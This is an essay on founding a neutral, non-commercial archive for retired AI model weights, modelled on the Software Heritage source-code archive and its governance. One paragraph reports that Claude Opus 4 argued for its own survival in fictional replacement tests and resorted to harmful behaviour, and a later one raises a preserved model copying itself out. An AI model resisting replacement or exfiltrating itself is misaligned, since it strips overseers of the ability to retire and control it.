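# Software Heritage as a template for a neutral archive of AI models

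## What Software Heritage is and why an archive of AI models is wanted

Software Heritage is a non-profit archive of publicly available source code, the text programmers write to create software. Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, launched it in June 2016 and develops it in partnership with UNESCO. The archive copies code from the sites where programmers publish it, keeps the copies for the long term, and lets anyone read and download them.

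No comparable institution appears to exist for the most capable AI models. The companies that build them often withdraw them from use within a year or two, and usually nobody outside the company holds a copy. Software Heritage has spent ten years working out how to keep other people's digital work on behalf of everyone, so it is a sensible starting point for anyone founding an archive of models. The analogy has a large weakness, though, because the code was already public when the archive copied it, while most leading developers keep their best models secret. Some of those models could also do serious harm if the wrong people obtained them.

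### A library of source code

Two computer scientists, Roberto Di Cosmo and Stefano Zacchiroli, came up with the idea for Software Heritage. In the letter that opens its *Activity Report 2025*, Di Cosmo, who directs the archive, recalls that in 2014 they saw a "digital dark age" coming. Others were already preserving web pages, but nobody was doing the same for the whole history of public code. Code was lost when a hosting platform shut down, a server disappeared, or a project's maintainer moved on. The letter doesn't include a count of the losses, and it is a founder's account in a document meant partly for sponsors. Still, the weakness is easy to see, since a program with thousands of users might have its full history on a single company's servers.

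The archive's stated mission is to collect, preserve and share all software source code. A program called a crawler does most of the collecting. It lists the projects on hosting sites such as GitHub and in software collections such as Debian, then loads each project with its record of past changes. Users can also ask the archive to save a particular project. To preserve the code, the archive stores each distinct file once, labels it with an identifier computed from its content, and has partner institutions run complete copies. It shares the code through a public website, where readers can see a project as it stood at each of the crawler's visits.

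By December 2025 the archive held over 27 billion distinct source files from more than 421 million projects. The director's letter in the report that gives these figures puts the number of files at 56 billion, but the lower number fits the report's other statistics and matches Inria (2026), whose January press release gives 27 billion files and 423 million projects. In 2021 the archive held 11 billion files from 168 million projects. It now takes up about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes), and a team of around twenty people looks after it.

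### Weights and retirement

An archive of models would mainly have to keep their weights. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever text a user enters. Training sets the weights and accounts for nearly all the expense. Afterwards, running the model requires only the weights, the program and suitable hardware.

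Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok-1 in March 2024. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) reports that the download was 318 gigabytes for 314 billion weights, about one byte each, and estimates that running the model would take 320 gigabytes of graphics memory. The storage that Software Heritage already uses would hold about six thousand files the size of that download. Today's frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, may well be much larger, but a lack of disk space is unlikely to stop anyone from archiving them.

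Grok-1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and keep them. With a closed-weight model, only the developer has the weights. Customers send requests to the developer's computers through a chat product or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer alone therefore controls how long the model stays in use.

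A model is retired when its developer withdraws it from public use. *Model deprecations*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the usual stages. A model is first "active", then "legacy" when it stops getting updates. It becomes "deprecated" once Anthropic sets a retirement date, and on that date it is retired and requests to it fail. OpenAI calls the last stage "shutdown". Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI gives at least six months for its generally available models. A model's life can be short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it a year later, on 5 August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026.

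None of these definitions covers the weights. The developer may have kept a retired model's weights or deleted them, and outsiders cannot tell which.

### What retirement does to research

The best measurement so far of what outsiders lose when models are retired comes from medicine. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, for original research since January 2022 that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract model names from more than 61,000 abstracts. Two people checked a sample of 50 extractions and found an average accuracy of 96.2%. Most of the errors were names that GPT-4o had missed. The researchers then compiled release and retirement dates for the 50 most frequently mentioned models. This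 left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting a paper that used two models as two mentions.

In 3,715 of the mentions, or 41.6%, the model had a confirmed retirement date within 730 days of the paper's publication. Peer review alone can take up much of the time a model is available. In 256 cases, the model had been retired before the paper appeared. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the clearest example, with a third of the 172 papers that used it published after Anthropic had retired it.

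Commercial models that researchers reach through a company's interface made up 77.7% of mentions, open-weight models made up 12.2%, and the rest were consumer products with no published versions. OpenAI's models accounted for 65.7% of mentions, so one company's shutdown schedule strongly affects which studies other scientists can repeat. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave the same shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which together account for 3,746 mentions.

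The 41.6% is probably already too low. Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their dates in the summer of 2026 and counted GPT-4o, with 1,318 mentions, as a model without a retirement date. In October OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining general-purpose versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, including the one the researchers had used to go through the abstracts. Every GPT-4o paper from mid-January 2025 onwards now falls inside the two-year window. If that covered all the GPT-4o papers, the share would rise to 56%, so the true figure lies somewhere between 41.6% and 56%.

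However, the study measures lost access rather than lost weights. Its table lists Claude Opus 3 as retired on 5 January 2026 and puts 84% of the papers that used it within two years of that date. Yet Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API, so a reader could try to repeat many of those experiments. The study also leaves out some other reasons a result may become unrepeatable. A company can alter a model without changing its name, and authors may omit the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The study did not count papers whose abstracts said only "ChatGPT", because nobody could tell which model they meant. An archive of weights would not help with those papers. It would remove one of several obstacles to repeating a result, but authors cannot remove that one themselves by being more careful.

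Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer open-weight models and archive the weights alongside the paper when results must stay reproducible for years. That is good advice for the 12.2% of studies that use open-weight models, but researchers studying a closed-weight model have no weights to deposit.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic has gone furthest in committing to preserve its models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It explained that it could not keep every model running because the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing weights is less demanding, and Anthropic called its promise a small,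 low-cost first step.

Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a better one is available, and researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. The third reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It mostly used acceptable means, but turned to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that a gentler retirement will give models less cause to do this. The fourth reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The case for an archive does not depend on the last two reasons, because the research value of old models is enough for a historian or a medical researcher to need one.

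Along with the weights, Anthropic promised to keep a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full procedure. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept it available because users and researchers found it unusually compelling, and gave it a newsletter to write. Anthropic added that it was not committing to do the same for every model. It has retired seven more since then, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. The company says it hopes to make past models publicly available again, but gives no date.

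In November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in his AI newsletter post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. A year later that still seems right. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, from 1 May 2025, just after OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT. Altman wrote that the company would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" and give them to historians some day, as TechRadar reported in *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. The post covers only GPT-4 and does not specify a year, a recipient or any conditions.

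OpenAI's current list of retirements gives dates and recommended replacements but no policy on weights. OpenAI (2026) also didn't mention weights when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, a decision it explained partly by saying that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once, in August 2025, and brought it back after users complained. It also tells developers that some of them may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team for a model after its shutdown date. This is decent evidence that OpenAI keeps the weights for months after withdrawing a model, but hardly any evidence that it will keep them for twenty years.

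Google publishes just as little about what happens to retired models. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes them as "permanently deactivated" and no longer accessible, which leaves open whether the company still has them. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked OpenAI to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after deprecation. Another developer, working independently in the Netherlands, sent Google a *Proposal* to release Gemini 2.5's weights when the model is retired, under a licence limited to research and preservation.

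xAI has a habit of doing something close to that, on an uncertain schedule. It published Grok-1, and then in August 2025 Grok 2.5, under a licence that, according to Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself*, forbids using the model to train or improve other AI models. Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported in February that he had repeated the promise with a one-word "Yes". Wolfrath and colleagues list Grok 3 as retired on 15 May 2026, and no release of its weights appears to have followed.

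The problem is milder for Meta's Llama models, because Meta published the weights and anyone may already have a copy. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore give them no retirement date. But being able to keep a copy doesn't mean anyone has committed to keeping one. Many people get open weights from Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts them, and a platform can close or change its rules. The same danger led Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli to start copying source code, and their solution would need little change to work for open-weight models.

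### What an outside keeper would add

The best preservation promise for closed-weight models is Anthropic's, and it guarantees nothing beyond the company's lifetime. If the company failed, its weights would be among its most valuable assets, and whoever took control of them would decide what happened to them. An archive that was a separate legal entity could keep a copy through a bankruptcy or a change of owner.

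Outsiders also cannot check the promise. Cryptographic methods let a holder show that it still has a file without handing it over, but Anthropic's published commitment doesn't include one, and there is only Altman's word for his hard drive. An independent copy makes it possible to detect later changes. Software Heritage reports that researchers at Télécom Paris used successive snapshots in its archive to find over 8.7 million destructive alterations to the recorded history of more than 1.2 million public code repositories. Some were harmless, but others removed passwords and similar secrets or changed the terms of a software licence. The archive still has the originals. Nobody can run an equivalent check on a closed-weight model.

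An archive could also give researchers access to old models. Weights on a company's disk are of no use to a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment from 2024, and so far the company alone decides which old models remain available and to whom. A third party could apply one published access rule to every developer's models. It would not have to let anyone download them, because a researcher can rerun a test by querying a model without holding its weights.

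The idea of such a body has come up mostly in passing. In a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Vale warned that the history of hosted models is already being lost. A commenter on the post doubted that any leading company would release old models freely and suggested "some kind of centralised charitable foundation". No institution appears to hold closed frontier weights on those terms, so any account of how one would work is an argument about design, without a track record to support it.

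There is also a serious argument against keeping everything. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom grants that Anthropic's reasons for preserving model weights add up to a considerable case, but he rejects one of them. He argues that if people must adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have deployed it. His main objection concerns a model that turns out, after release, to be able to help build biological weapons or to improve itself, since tests before release can miss such abilities. Keeping that model's weights might be unacceptably reckless because a thief could take them or the AI could copy itself out, and he concludes that Anthropic should not have committed to preserving weights at all. One reader replied that the company could hold such a model offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study it until it was deleted on a fixed date.

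The objection is stronger for an outside archive, because a second copy gives attackers another target. It does not apply to the many older models that newer open-weight models have long since matched in ability, and those make up a large part of what historians and medical researchers would want. For the rest, a model archive would need some rule about what to refuse and what to destroy. Software Heritage needs such a rule less, because if it deleted its copy of a dangerous program, other copies would usually survive.

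## Writing a non-commercial mandate

The founders of a model archive would have to write down its purpose before choosing a host or asking for money, and they would almost certainly call it non-commercial. That word can mean at least three things: the archive makes no profit and puts any surplus back into its work, it sells nothing, or it limits what other people earn from the things it keeps. An archive can fit one of these meanings without fitting all three. A non-profit museum may sell tickets, and a free public library lets a novelist make money from what she read there.

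Software Heritage has fully adopted only the first meaning. Its *Terms of use for bulk access*, the rules for people who analyse the collection on a large scale, describe it as a non-profit initiative. But under its *Membership Program* for 2024–2025, organisations paid between €50,000 and more than €250,000 a year to join the interest group on source code and AI, and the top tier included a say in the archive's strategy. Anyone could still read the code for free, so members were paying for influence and early information.

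The bulk terms do not ban commercial use. They forbid copying significant parts of the archive, bypassing its quotas, and misusing personal data, for instance by mass-mailing developers. Users must also follow each program's own licence. Software Heritage's *Ethical Charter for using the archive data* welcomes "value-added applications". Digital Public Goods Alliance's *SWH* (2026), the archive's entry in a registry of digital public goods, mentions that many companies train AI models on the archive's datasets. Allowing commercial use is reasonable for an archive that doesn't own what it keeps. Free software licences let people use a program for any purpose, including making money, and a ban would take back a right that developers had granted.

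### The 2023 principles on language models

Software Heritage's rules on AI training are the closest it has come to limiting what others gain from the archive. By 2023 it was getting inquiries about training language models on the archive, and that October Software Heritage (2023) published three principles for doing so. Developers must release the resulting models under "a suitable open license", with the documentation and tools needed to use them. They must identify the training data exactly, for example by publishing its SWHIDs, the archive's content-based identifiers. Where possible, authors should be able to exclude their code before training begins.

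The principles were based on the argument that companies were already building such models and would continue whatever the archive did, so the useful question was how they built them and who benefited. The first principle therefore allows commercial use. A company can sell a service based on a model trained on the archive as long as it also releases the model.

The second principle takes a cooperative developer very little effort to follow. A list of SWHIDs is far smaller than the files it identifies, and anyone with the list can fetch those files from the archive, look for their own code, or check whether the answers to a test were in the training data. The third principle is weaker. It applies only "where possible", and it ends when training starts because nobody has a dependable way to remove one author's code from a finished model.

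The statement ends by offering to "consider collaborating" with organisations that commit to the principles. The principles are therefore conditions for the archive's help, and are much weaker than a licence that binds everyone who uses the code.

### StarCoder2 and the developers who objected

In February 2024, BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released StarCoder2, the first model to put the principles into practice. To build the dataset, the team started from a September 2023 version of the archive's index, took the latest state of the main branch of every GitHub project, and downloaded the files (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). The dataset covers more than 600 programming languages. In 32 popular ones, 784 million files remained after the team removed near-duplicates, and 528 million went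 into training the largest model.

The team had no licence on record for 97% of the projects, so it scanned the files for licence texts and sorted them into groups. It kept code under permissive licences, which ask for little more than credit, and code with no licence. It left out copyleft code, whose authors allow reuse on condition that derived programs carry the same licence, because it was unsure how that community felt about AI training and because there was relatively little of it. Oddly, this meant including code whose authors had given no permission while leaving out code whose authors had given conditional permission.

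Software Heritage's *Pioneering the Future of Code Preservation and AI with StarCoder2* (2024) called the model "fully aligned" with the principles. For the first principle, BigCode released the weights under an OpenRAIL licence. BigCode's *How we manage IP* explains that this licence allows free reuse but forbids certain uses on ethical grounds. Many free software developers wouldn't call that open, and the word "suitable" in the principle leaves room for the disagreement. The model clearly meets the second principle, at least for the source code, because BigCode published the SWHIDs. For the third, Lozhkov and colleagues removed the code of developers who had opted out.

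A developer who posts as see shy jo called the third principle too weak and a "figleaf for extractive behavior". Zacchiroli, the archive's co-founder, replied in the same thread by asking how to strengthen the principles. He argued that language models for code exist anyway, so free software activists need free ones. Another participant proposed asking authors for permission instead of letting them opt out afterwards, and another wanted every licence's attribution terms honoured. Zacchiroli suggested, half seriously, attaching one enormous file of credits to everything the model produced, and see shy jo said that would be fine.

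The most specific charges came from Ian Eure on the mailing list of GNU Guix, a software distribution that falls back on Software Heritage when a program's original source disappears. Courtès (2024), in *Concerns/questions around Software Heritage Archive*, quotes him as saying that StarCoder2 broke the second principle by including unlicensed code, and the third because opt-out requests had gone unanswered for nearly a year and BigCode had honoured only one. Eure misread the second principle, which requires developers to identify code and doesn't mention licences. His point about opting out is more serious and hard to reconcile with the description "fully aligned". A complaint on Hugging Face headed *Legal issue(s)* made the better argument about licences, which was that code without one is "all rights reserved" and that the dataset drops the notices that even permissive licences require.

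Courtès, a Guix developer, asked people to wait for the archive's answer. By May 2024 he had found from a spot check that the dataset left out copyleft code such as Guix. This settled his main concern, though he still thought the principles were weakly worded. Tournier (2024), in the same thread, pointed out that authors who publish free software have given up the right to forbid uses they dislike. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Software Heritage presents itself as an "ethical alternative" to private AI training, but tells authors that only a private repository is sure to stay out of every model.

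The main gap has been enforcement. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2*, anyone training a model on the dataset must follow the principles, and bulk downloads require an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria. Yet at a meeting on open AI models in Paris in May 2026, Di Cosmo, the archive's director, used a slide to tell the audience that they were all using The Stack v2 and to ask who was respecting the principles or contributing back (Di Cosmo, 2026, *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons*). Slides for a talk are weak evidence, but they suggest that the archive has no routine way of checking who complies or contributes.

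A developer who dislikes the conditions can also avoid them entirely by getting the code elsewhere. The principles constrained developers only while the archive was the easiest place to get it. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly for The Stack v3 instead of using the archive, and released the result under a licence that permits commercial use. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* lists 224 million projects.

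### CodeCommons and the new services

Software Heritage has responded by making itself more useful to AI developers. Its main project for this is CodeCommons, which the French state pays for through its France 2030 investment programme. IEEE Spectrum's *CodeCommons Is a New Project for Open Source Coding AIs* (2025) described it as a two-year project at its launch in January 2025, while Di Cosmo now gives its length as 32 months and its budget as €5 million. The aim is to collect and sort code once, so that each AI company doesn't have to, and to record where every file came from.

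Some of that now exists. The archive has begun to record programming languages, known security flaws and the discussions around a project, and it has prototypes for finding similar pieces of code. In tests on a 10,000-core cluster in Grenoble, Software Heritage reached 30,000 file reads a second. It is also working with standards groups on a machine-readable way for authors to refuse AI training, which would fix part of the problem with the third principle. Di Cosmo acknowledges that tracing a model's output back to the code it learned from remains difficult.

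Software Heritage's *Project presentation and applications to AI* calls the planned product a "self service shop". An AI developer would ask for, say, Python code from the last two years with certain licences and no known vulnerabilities, and get a dataset. A sample request in Software Heritage's activity report lists the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, as one to include. This is only an example, but the exclusion of copyleft code had reassured Courtès in 2024.

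Sponsors heard about the wider plan on 28 January 2026. The agenda in *Software Heritage sponsor meeting* (Zacchiroli, 2026) includes "A new phase: products and services for all stakeholders", a "Dataset Factory", a report of strategic insights about software, and sessions on cybersecurity and industry. Two months later, Software Heritage (2026) announced that the time for proving the concept was over and an era of "industrial utility in AI and cybersecurity" had begun. The archive has also appointed a head of partnerships for industry and the public sector. Its new advisory board still has to work out a sustainable financial model, so it may not have been settled who will pay for what.

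The security work shows what such a service can offer. Projects often start as copies of other projects, called forks, and inherit the originals' flaws. Zacchiroli's team took 7,162 projects with known vulnerabilities and traced them through the archive to 1.7 million forks whose latest version might still be vulnerable. The researchers checked 152 cases by hand and confirmed 135 serious flaws. No single hosting site could have done this, because the forks are spread over many sites. But a list of unfixed flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer, so Zacchiroli asked the sponsors whether the archive should publish the results through a public interface.

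### Does this pay for preservation or replace it?

There is a good case that the services fund preservation. An archive has costs every year, while a grant such as the one for CodeCommons runs out. AI companies train on public code whether or not they support the archive, so charging them for sorted datasets would recover some money from those who gain most. Much of the work also helps other users. A historian can use better search, and a maintainer who learns about an inherited flaw can fix it.

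The case against depending on AI developers for income is that it gives the archive a financial reason not to tighten its rules on AI training, even if the programmers who wrote the code ask for tighter rules. The archive's team is also small, and engineers who build datasets have less time to rescue code from sites that are about to close. Di Cosmo's Sorbonne lecture, *Towards A New Era for Software Engineering, Cybersecurity, and AI* (2026), listed six "strategic levers" for the archive: research, compliance, cybersecurity, resilience, transparent AI and metrics. It did not list cultural heritage, though it featured the guidance code from Apollo 11.

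There is little sign so far that preservation has suffered. The collection grew from 27 to 28 billion files between December 2025 and March 2026, and the archive is preparing to cover two more large software collections. I think the risk lies in the future, because the mission depends mostly on the convictions of the people who run the archive rather than on its written commitments. Software Heritage can change its bulk terms at its sole discretion by posting a notice on its website, and the 2023 principles are a statement of intent.

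### Why weights need a stricter mandate

A model archive couldn't rely on convictions alone, because closed weights are a product. Reading an archived program takes nothing from its author, who had already published it, but querying an archived Claude model instead of paying Anthropic may take a sale from the company. Someone who copies the weights can use them to compete with Anthropic, and a rival could collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation.

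Retiring a model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Few ChatGPT users were still choosing GPT-4o when OpenAI announced its removal, so the market for it was small. But Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying subscribers, and a free copy elsewhere would compete with that.

The 2023 principles would need changes to suit an archive of AI models. A rule that everything derived from the archive must be given away would deter any developer with closed weights. It is still worth requiring users to identify the material exactly, since researchers ought to name the version of the model they used when they publish a study. Developers would not need the opt-out, because they must agree before the archive receives anything.

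Hugging Face could avoid Software Heritage's 2023 principles by getting the same code from GitHub. A model archive would be in a stronger position with retired closed-weight models, because researchers could get them nowhere else, except perhaps from their developers. Conditions on open-weight models would be as easy to avoid as those principles, so the archive should keep these models under their existing licences.

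### Five draft clauses

The following clauses are for deposited closed-weight models. No archive has tried them, and a lawyer would need to rewrite them for the country where the archive is based.

> The archive will not run a deposited model as a service for customers, or let anyone else do so. People may use the model for research, teaching and checking published results, within limits the archive publishes.

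A non-commercial mandate stops the archive from becoming a cheap supplier of old models. It could fail because research and commerce overlap. A drug company's scientist who repeats a published experiment is doing both. Excluding people by employer would shut out some of those who most need to check biomedical results, while judging by purpose would mean taking applicants at their word. A cap on volume would be easier to enforce, since a commercial product needs a constant stream of answers and a replication needs one batch. Software Heritage already sets quotas and can permanently ban people who get around them.

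> Nobody may use a deposited model's answers to train a model that competes with the depositor's.

Without this clause, rivals could use the archive for distillation. xAI's licence for Grok 2.5 already contains a similar ban. But the archive can't track what happens to a model's answers once they leave its computers. A researcher may legitimately publish ten thousand of them with a paper, and someone who never agreed to the clause can then train on them. The clause could also be too broad, because a large developer competes with almost everybody and might object to a university training a small model to study how bias passes between models. An exception for models that nobody sells or releases would prevent most of these objections.

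Under Software Heritage's bulk access terms, the penalty for breaking the rules is loss of access, but violators may keep using what they have already extracted, subject to the code's own licences. If a model archive copied this, someone who broke its rules by distilling a model could keep the profits. To prevent that, the archive would have to demand deletion, which it could rarely verify.

> The archive may not grant access to a model, or to anything it makes from one, in exchange for a payment, gift or membership. It may charge users the cost of running a model for them, at one published rate.

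The danger is that the archive will favour rich users and come to depend on them. I have included "anything the archive makes from one" because the pressure on Software Heritage has come from datasets and security services, while reading the code has stayed free. Under a narrower ban, an archive could sell collections of a model's answers and still have customers to please. The second sentence allows charges because running a large model takes expensive hardware, and an archive that could charge nothing might be able to keep models but not run them. It is also the weak point, because "cost" may grow to include salaries and then a reserve for bad years. Outside auditors would have to check the rate.

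> The archive holds the weights but does not own them. If it closes, they pass to another non-profit body that accepts these clauses. If none does so within two years, the archive returns them to the depositor or destroys them.

A dissolution clause is meant to keep a liquidator from selling the collection. Software Heritage's bulk-access terms allow it to transfer its agreements with users to another body, without setting conditions on which body. BigCode has a more cautious plan for *The Stack*. If it can no longer maintain the dataset, it will stop distributing it in its current form and further restrict its uses, including for training new models. Closing a model archive would be harder, because deleting its copy of a model might destroy the last one. By then, the depositor may also be gone and its assets sold to an unforeseen buyer, and the host country's insolvency law may override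 the clause. The founders could reduce these risks by finding a successor at the start and getting its signed agreement.

> Nobody may relax these clauses for a model already in the archive without the depositor's consent. The first two clauses lapse once an open-weight model can do everything the deposited model can.

A developer would be foolish to give weights to an archive that could change its promises just by posting a notice. The second sentence keeps commercial restrictions from lasting after the commercial reason for them is gone, but leaves any safety limits on access in place. Developers would argue over whether an open-weight model matched theirs, and newer models may never match some behaviour of an old one, so the mandate should name the tests in advance and set a latest date for the commercial restrictions to end. It should also name someone who can give or refuse consent after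 a depositor has gone out of business. Otherwise the clauses could become impossible to change just when the archive is the only one left holding the weights.

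## Choosing a host and keeping it neutral

Software Heritage could not sign the clauses drafted above, because it is not a legal entity. It started as a project inside Inria and has been a fund inside Inria's foundation since 2018. This arrangement has worked for an archive of public code, but a developer handing over secret weights would first ask which organisation would be legally responsible for them and who could give that organisation orders.

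### From research project to sheltered foundation

Inria set up the project in 2015 with a team of two. In its launch statement, *Software Heritage* (2016), the institute promised a reference catalogue of code for industry and a large research instrument for computer scientists.

A regional education authority approved the future host, the Fondation Inria, on 6 February 2017, according to Inria's group accounts, *Comptes consolidés au 31 décembre 2022*. The foundation is a *fondation partenariale*, which the French research ministry's handbook, *Guide fondations partenariales*, defines as a private legal person that a public body initiates and an administrative authority authorises. Software Heritage became a sheltered foundation within the Fondation Inria in 2018. Software Heritage's *The next chapter* (2025) gives the reason as "to manage funds".

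Under French law, the founders of a sheltered foundation irrevocably commit assets to a purpose of public interest, and a host foundation holds those assets for them. A sponsor can therefore give money for the archive and expect the host to spend it on the archive. According to Admical's *Tableau comparatif des véhicules juridiques* (2026), a comparison from an association that promotes corporate giving, the sheltered foundation's purpose must be connected with the host's. Fidal (2021), a law firm, notes that a sheltered foundation has no legal personality, so the archive can't hire anyone, own a server, sign a contract or go to court. The host has to do all of that, and the law leaves it most decisions other than what the money is for.

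Grant records follow this pattern. The Sloan Foundation, an American charity, gave the Inria Foundation a grant for tools to track academic software and listed Di Cosmo as the investigator (Sloan Foundation, *Inria Fondation*, 2025). *Software Heritage*, from the French open science programme Ouvrir la science, also names the Inria Foundation as lead institution for an earlier grant.

Other rights stayed with Inria. The institute registered the name as a trademark, according to Software Heritage's *Content and privacy policy*. Outside programmers who contribute to the archive's own software must license their work to Inria under an agreement that Software Heritage (2020) updated two years after the sheltered foundation began. The agreement contains two good safeguards. Inria may publish the contributions only under free and open-source licences, and it may transfer the agreement to any non-profit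 body that takes over the archive's mission, which suggests that someone expected the archive to leave Inria one day.

Di Cosmo runs the archive, but Inria seems to have the final say. Inria's accounts describe the foundation as under its "exclusive control" and include the foundation's finances in full. Motherbase's *Fondation Inria*, an undated entry in a company database, quotes Bruno Sportisse as both chief executive of Inria and president of the foundation. Inria may even be able to close the foundation by withdrawing, if it is the only founder and the foundation has no end date. Le Déaut, in *Amendement no 574 (Rect)*, proposed letting foundations of this type exist without an end date so that they could shelter other foundations more easily, and the National Assembly adopted the change. An open-ended foundation of this type dissolves when its money runs out or all its founders withdraw.

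### What UNESCO contributes

UNESCO signed its agreement with Inria in April 2017 and renewed it in December 2021 and January 2026. Chausson (2017), writing for the European Commission's open source observatory, reported that UNESCO would publicise the project by organising debates and conferences. Funding came from Inria and companies including Intel and Huawei. Di Cosmo had told a French news site that the partnership gave the archive's mission "a political and societal dimension".

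François Hollande, then president of France, was the guest of honour at the signing ceremony. Over three hundred people came, including official delegations from the United States, China, Italy and the Netherlands, according to Software Heritage's *Raising awareness for Software Source Code preservation and access* (2017). A small team in Paris could hardly have brought those governments together by itself. UNESCO also hosted the archive's public opening in 2018 and, jointly with Inria, an international call to protect source code in 2019.

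The 2026 renewal adds policy work. Software Heritage describes a five-year programme that should produce policies to protect code and other public goods for education, science and AI. It is too early to judge the results.

UNESCO does not appear to pay for the archive or to have a vote in running it. The announcements mention neither, and nobody from UNESCO sits on the archive's advisory board. If Inria, a French institute, decided to close or move the archive, UNESCO appears to have no power to stop it. UNESCO could object in public, which might well embarrass Inria.

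A model archive would benefit from the same kind of support, especially in talks with governments that distrust each other. But UNESCO's backing may help less with the US government, whose State Department announced in July 2025 that the United States would leave the organisation at the end of 2026.

### Recognition as a digital public good

Software Heritage gained another endorsement in January 2026, when the Digital Public Goods Alliance added it to a registry of open technology that supports the United Nations' development goals. According to the review log in the Alliance's *Software Heritage Archive* (2026), the archive applied in November 2025, and a first reviewer failed it on several points, including whether it depended on proprietary technology and whether users could get the data out. The archive sent clarifications, and a second reviewer approved it on 16 January.

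The reviewers also passed the archive on "clear ownership", and the entry gives the owner as "INRIA and Fondation INRIA", but they had no criterion for whether an owner is independent. They checked for open licensing, documentation and privacy, among other things, using information that the archive supplies and updates each year. The label may help with funders and ministries, but it gives the archive no legal protection. A collection of closed weights probably couldn't earn the label, since open licensing is one of the criteria.

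### The plan to become independent

By June 2025 Software Heritage had concluded that the sheltered foundation was no longer enough and that it needed "a more autonomous structure" to keep its operations stable and let its decisions keep pace with technology. It appointed a new advisory board to guide the change, replacing one from around 2017. The board is to help find a legal structure, work out an economic model that keeps the archive non-profit, build a team able to run an autonomous organisation, and strengthen partnerships around the world.

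The board has fourteen members, four of them affiliated with Inria. The others include employees of Amazon and of the software company Anaconda, the head of the Eclipse Foundation, which looks after open-source projects, and academics from the United States, Brazil and Japan. The membership is broad for a French project, though no member comes from a Chinese institution. The board can recommend independence, but Inria would presumably have to agree to transfer the name and whatever else it owns.

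In early 2026 Software Heritage still said its board would guide it towards becoming a "fully independent, global multi-stakeholder organization", and in March the Inria Foundation was still its host. No new legal form appears to have been announced by December 2026. A new archive that copied the current arrangement would be adopting one that Software Heritage has decided to leave.

Starting inside the Fondation Inria may still have been the right choice. The foundation's 2019 accounts, which accompany KPMG's *Rapport du commissaire aux comptes sur les comptes annuels*, show an organisation with an average of four employees and one more on loan from Inria, which also lent it offices and furniture free of charge. Software Heritage's unspent funds appear in the accounts as one line among several, alongside those for the programming language OCaml and the machine-learning library scikit-learn.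 The archive could share an accountant and an auditor and concentrate on collecting code. The disadvantage came later, because an organisation that has never employed its own staff or held its own contracts must build a great deal before it can leave its host.

### Neutral towards its founder?

The same accounts show how easily Inria could move an activity out of its foundation. InriaSoft, a programme that supported open-source software from Inria's research teams, operated inside the foundation until Inria made software development central to its new strategy. On 25 October 2018 an Inria committee backed bringing the programme in-house. The foundation's board approved the transfer on 6 November, Inria's chief executive confirmed it on 12 November, and the staff moved on 1 December.

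Absorbing the programme made sense because it served Inria's own software and fitted the institute's legal and tax position better than the foundation's. The accounts record no dispute. Inria would find it much harder to absorb an archive that has outside sponsors, irrevocably committed funds and an agreement with UNESCO. The case is therefore good evidence that the foundation would offer little resistance, though we can infer little from it about what Inria would want to do with Software Heritage.

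Who hosts Software Heritage hardly matters to the people whose source code it holds, because Inria has little to gain from hiding or changing a public program and other institutions hold complete copies.

Holding closed weights would put Inria in a different position. Inria says that it supports the French state's digital research strategy, that its subjects include AI and digital technologies for defence, and that one purpose of its work is France's digital sovereignty. An American developer would be depositing its most valuable secrets with an institute whose job includes helping France depend less on American technology. Inria might handle them properly, but the developer would have to trust it to do so.

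### Neutral towards companies?

Software Heritage's *Sponsors* lists IBM and Microsoft as the archive's top-tier "diamond" sponsors. Microsoft also owns GitHub, the largest source of the code in the archive. Software Heritage still warns publicly that about three-quarters of the world's public software sits on GitHub alone, and that the platform's owner could cut off access or delete code. This is mildly encouraging, because an archive whose sponsors controlled its public statements would probably avoid criticising dependence on GitHub. It isn't a severe test, though, because Microsoft loses little business when somebody else keeps a spare copy of free software.

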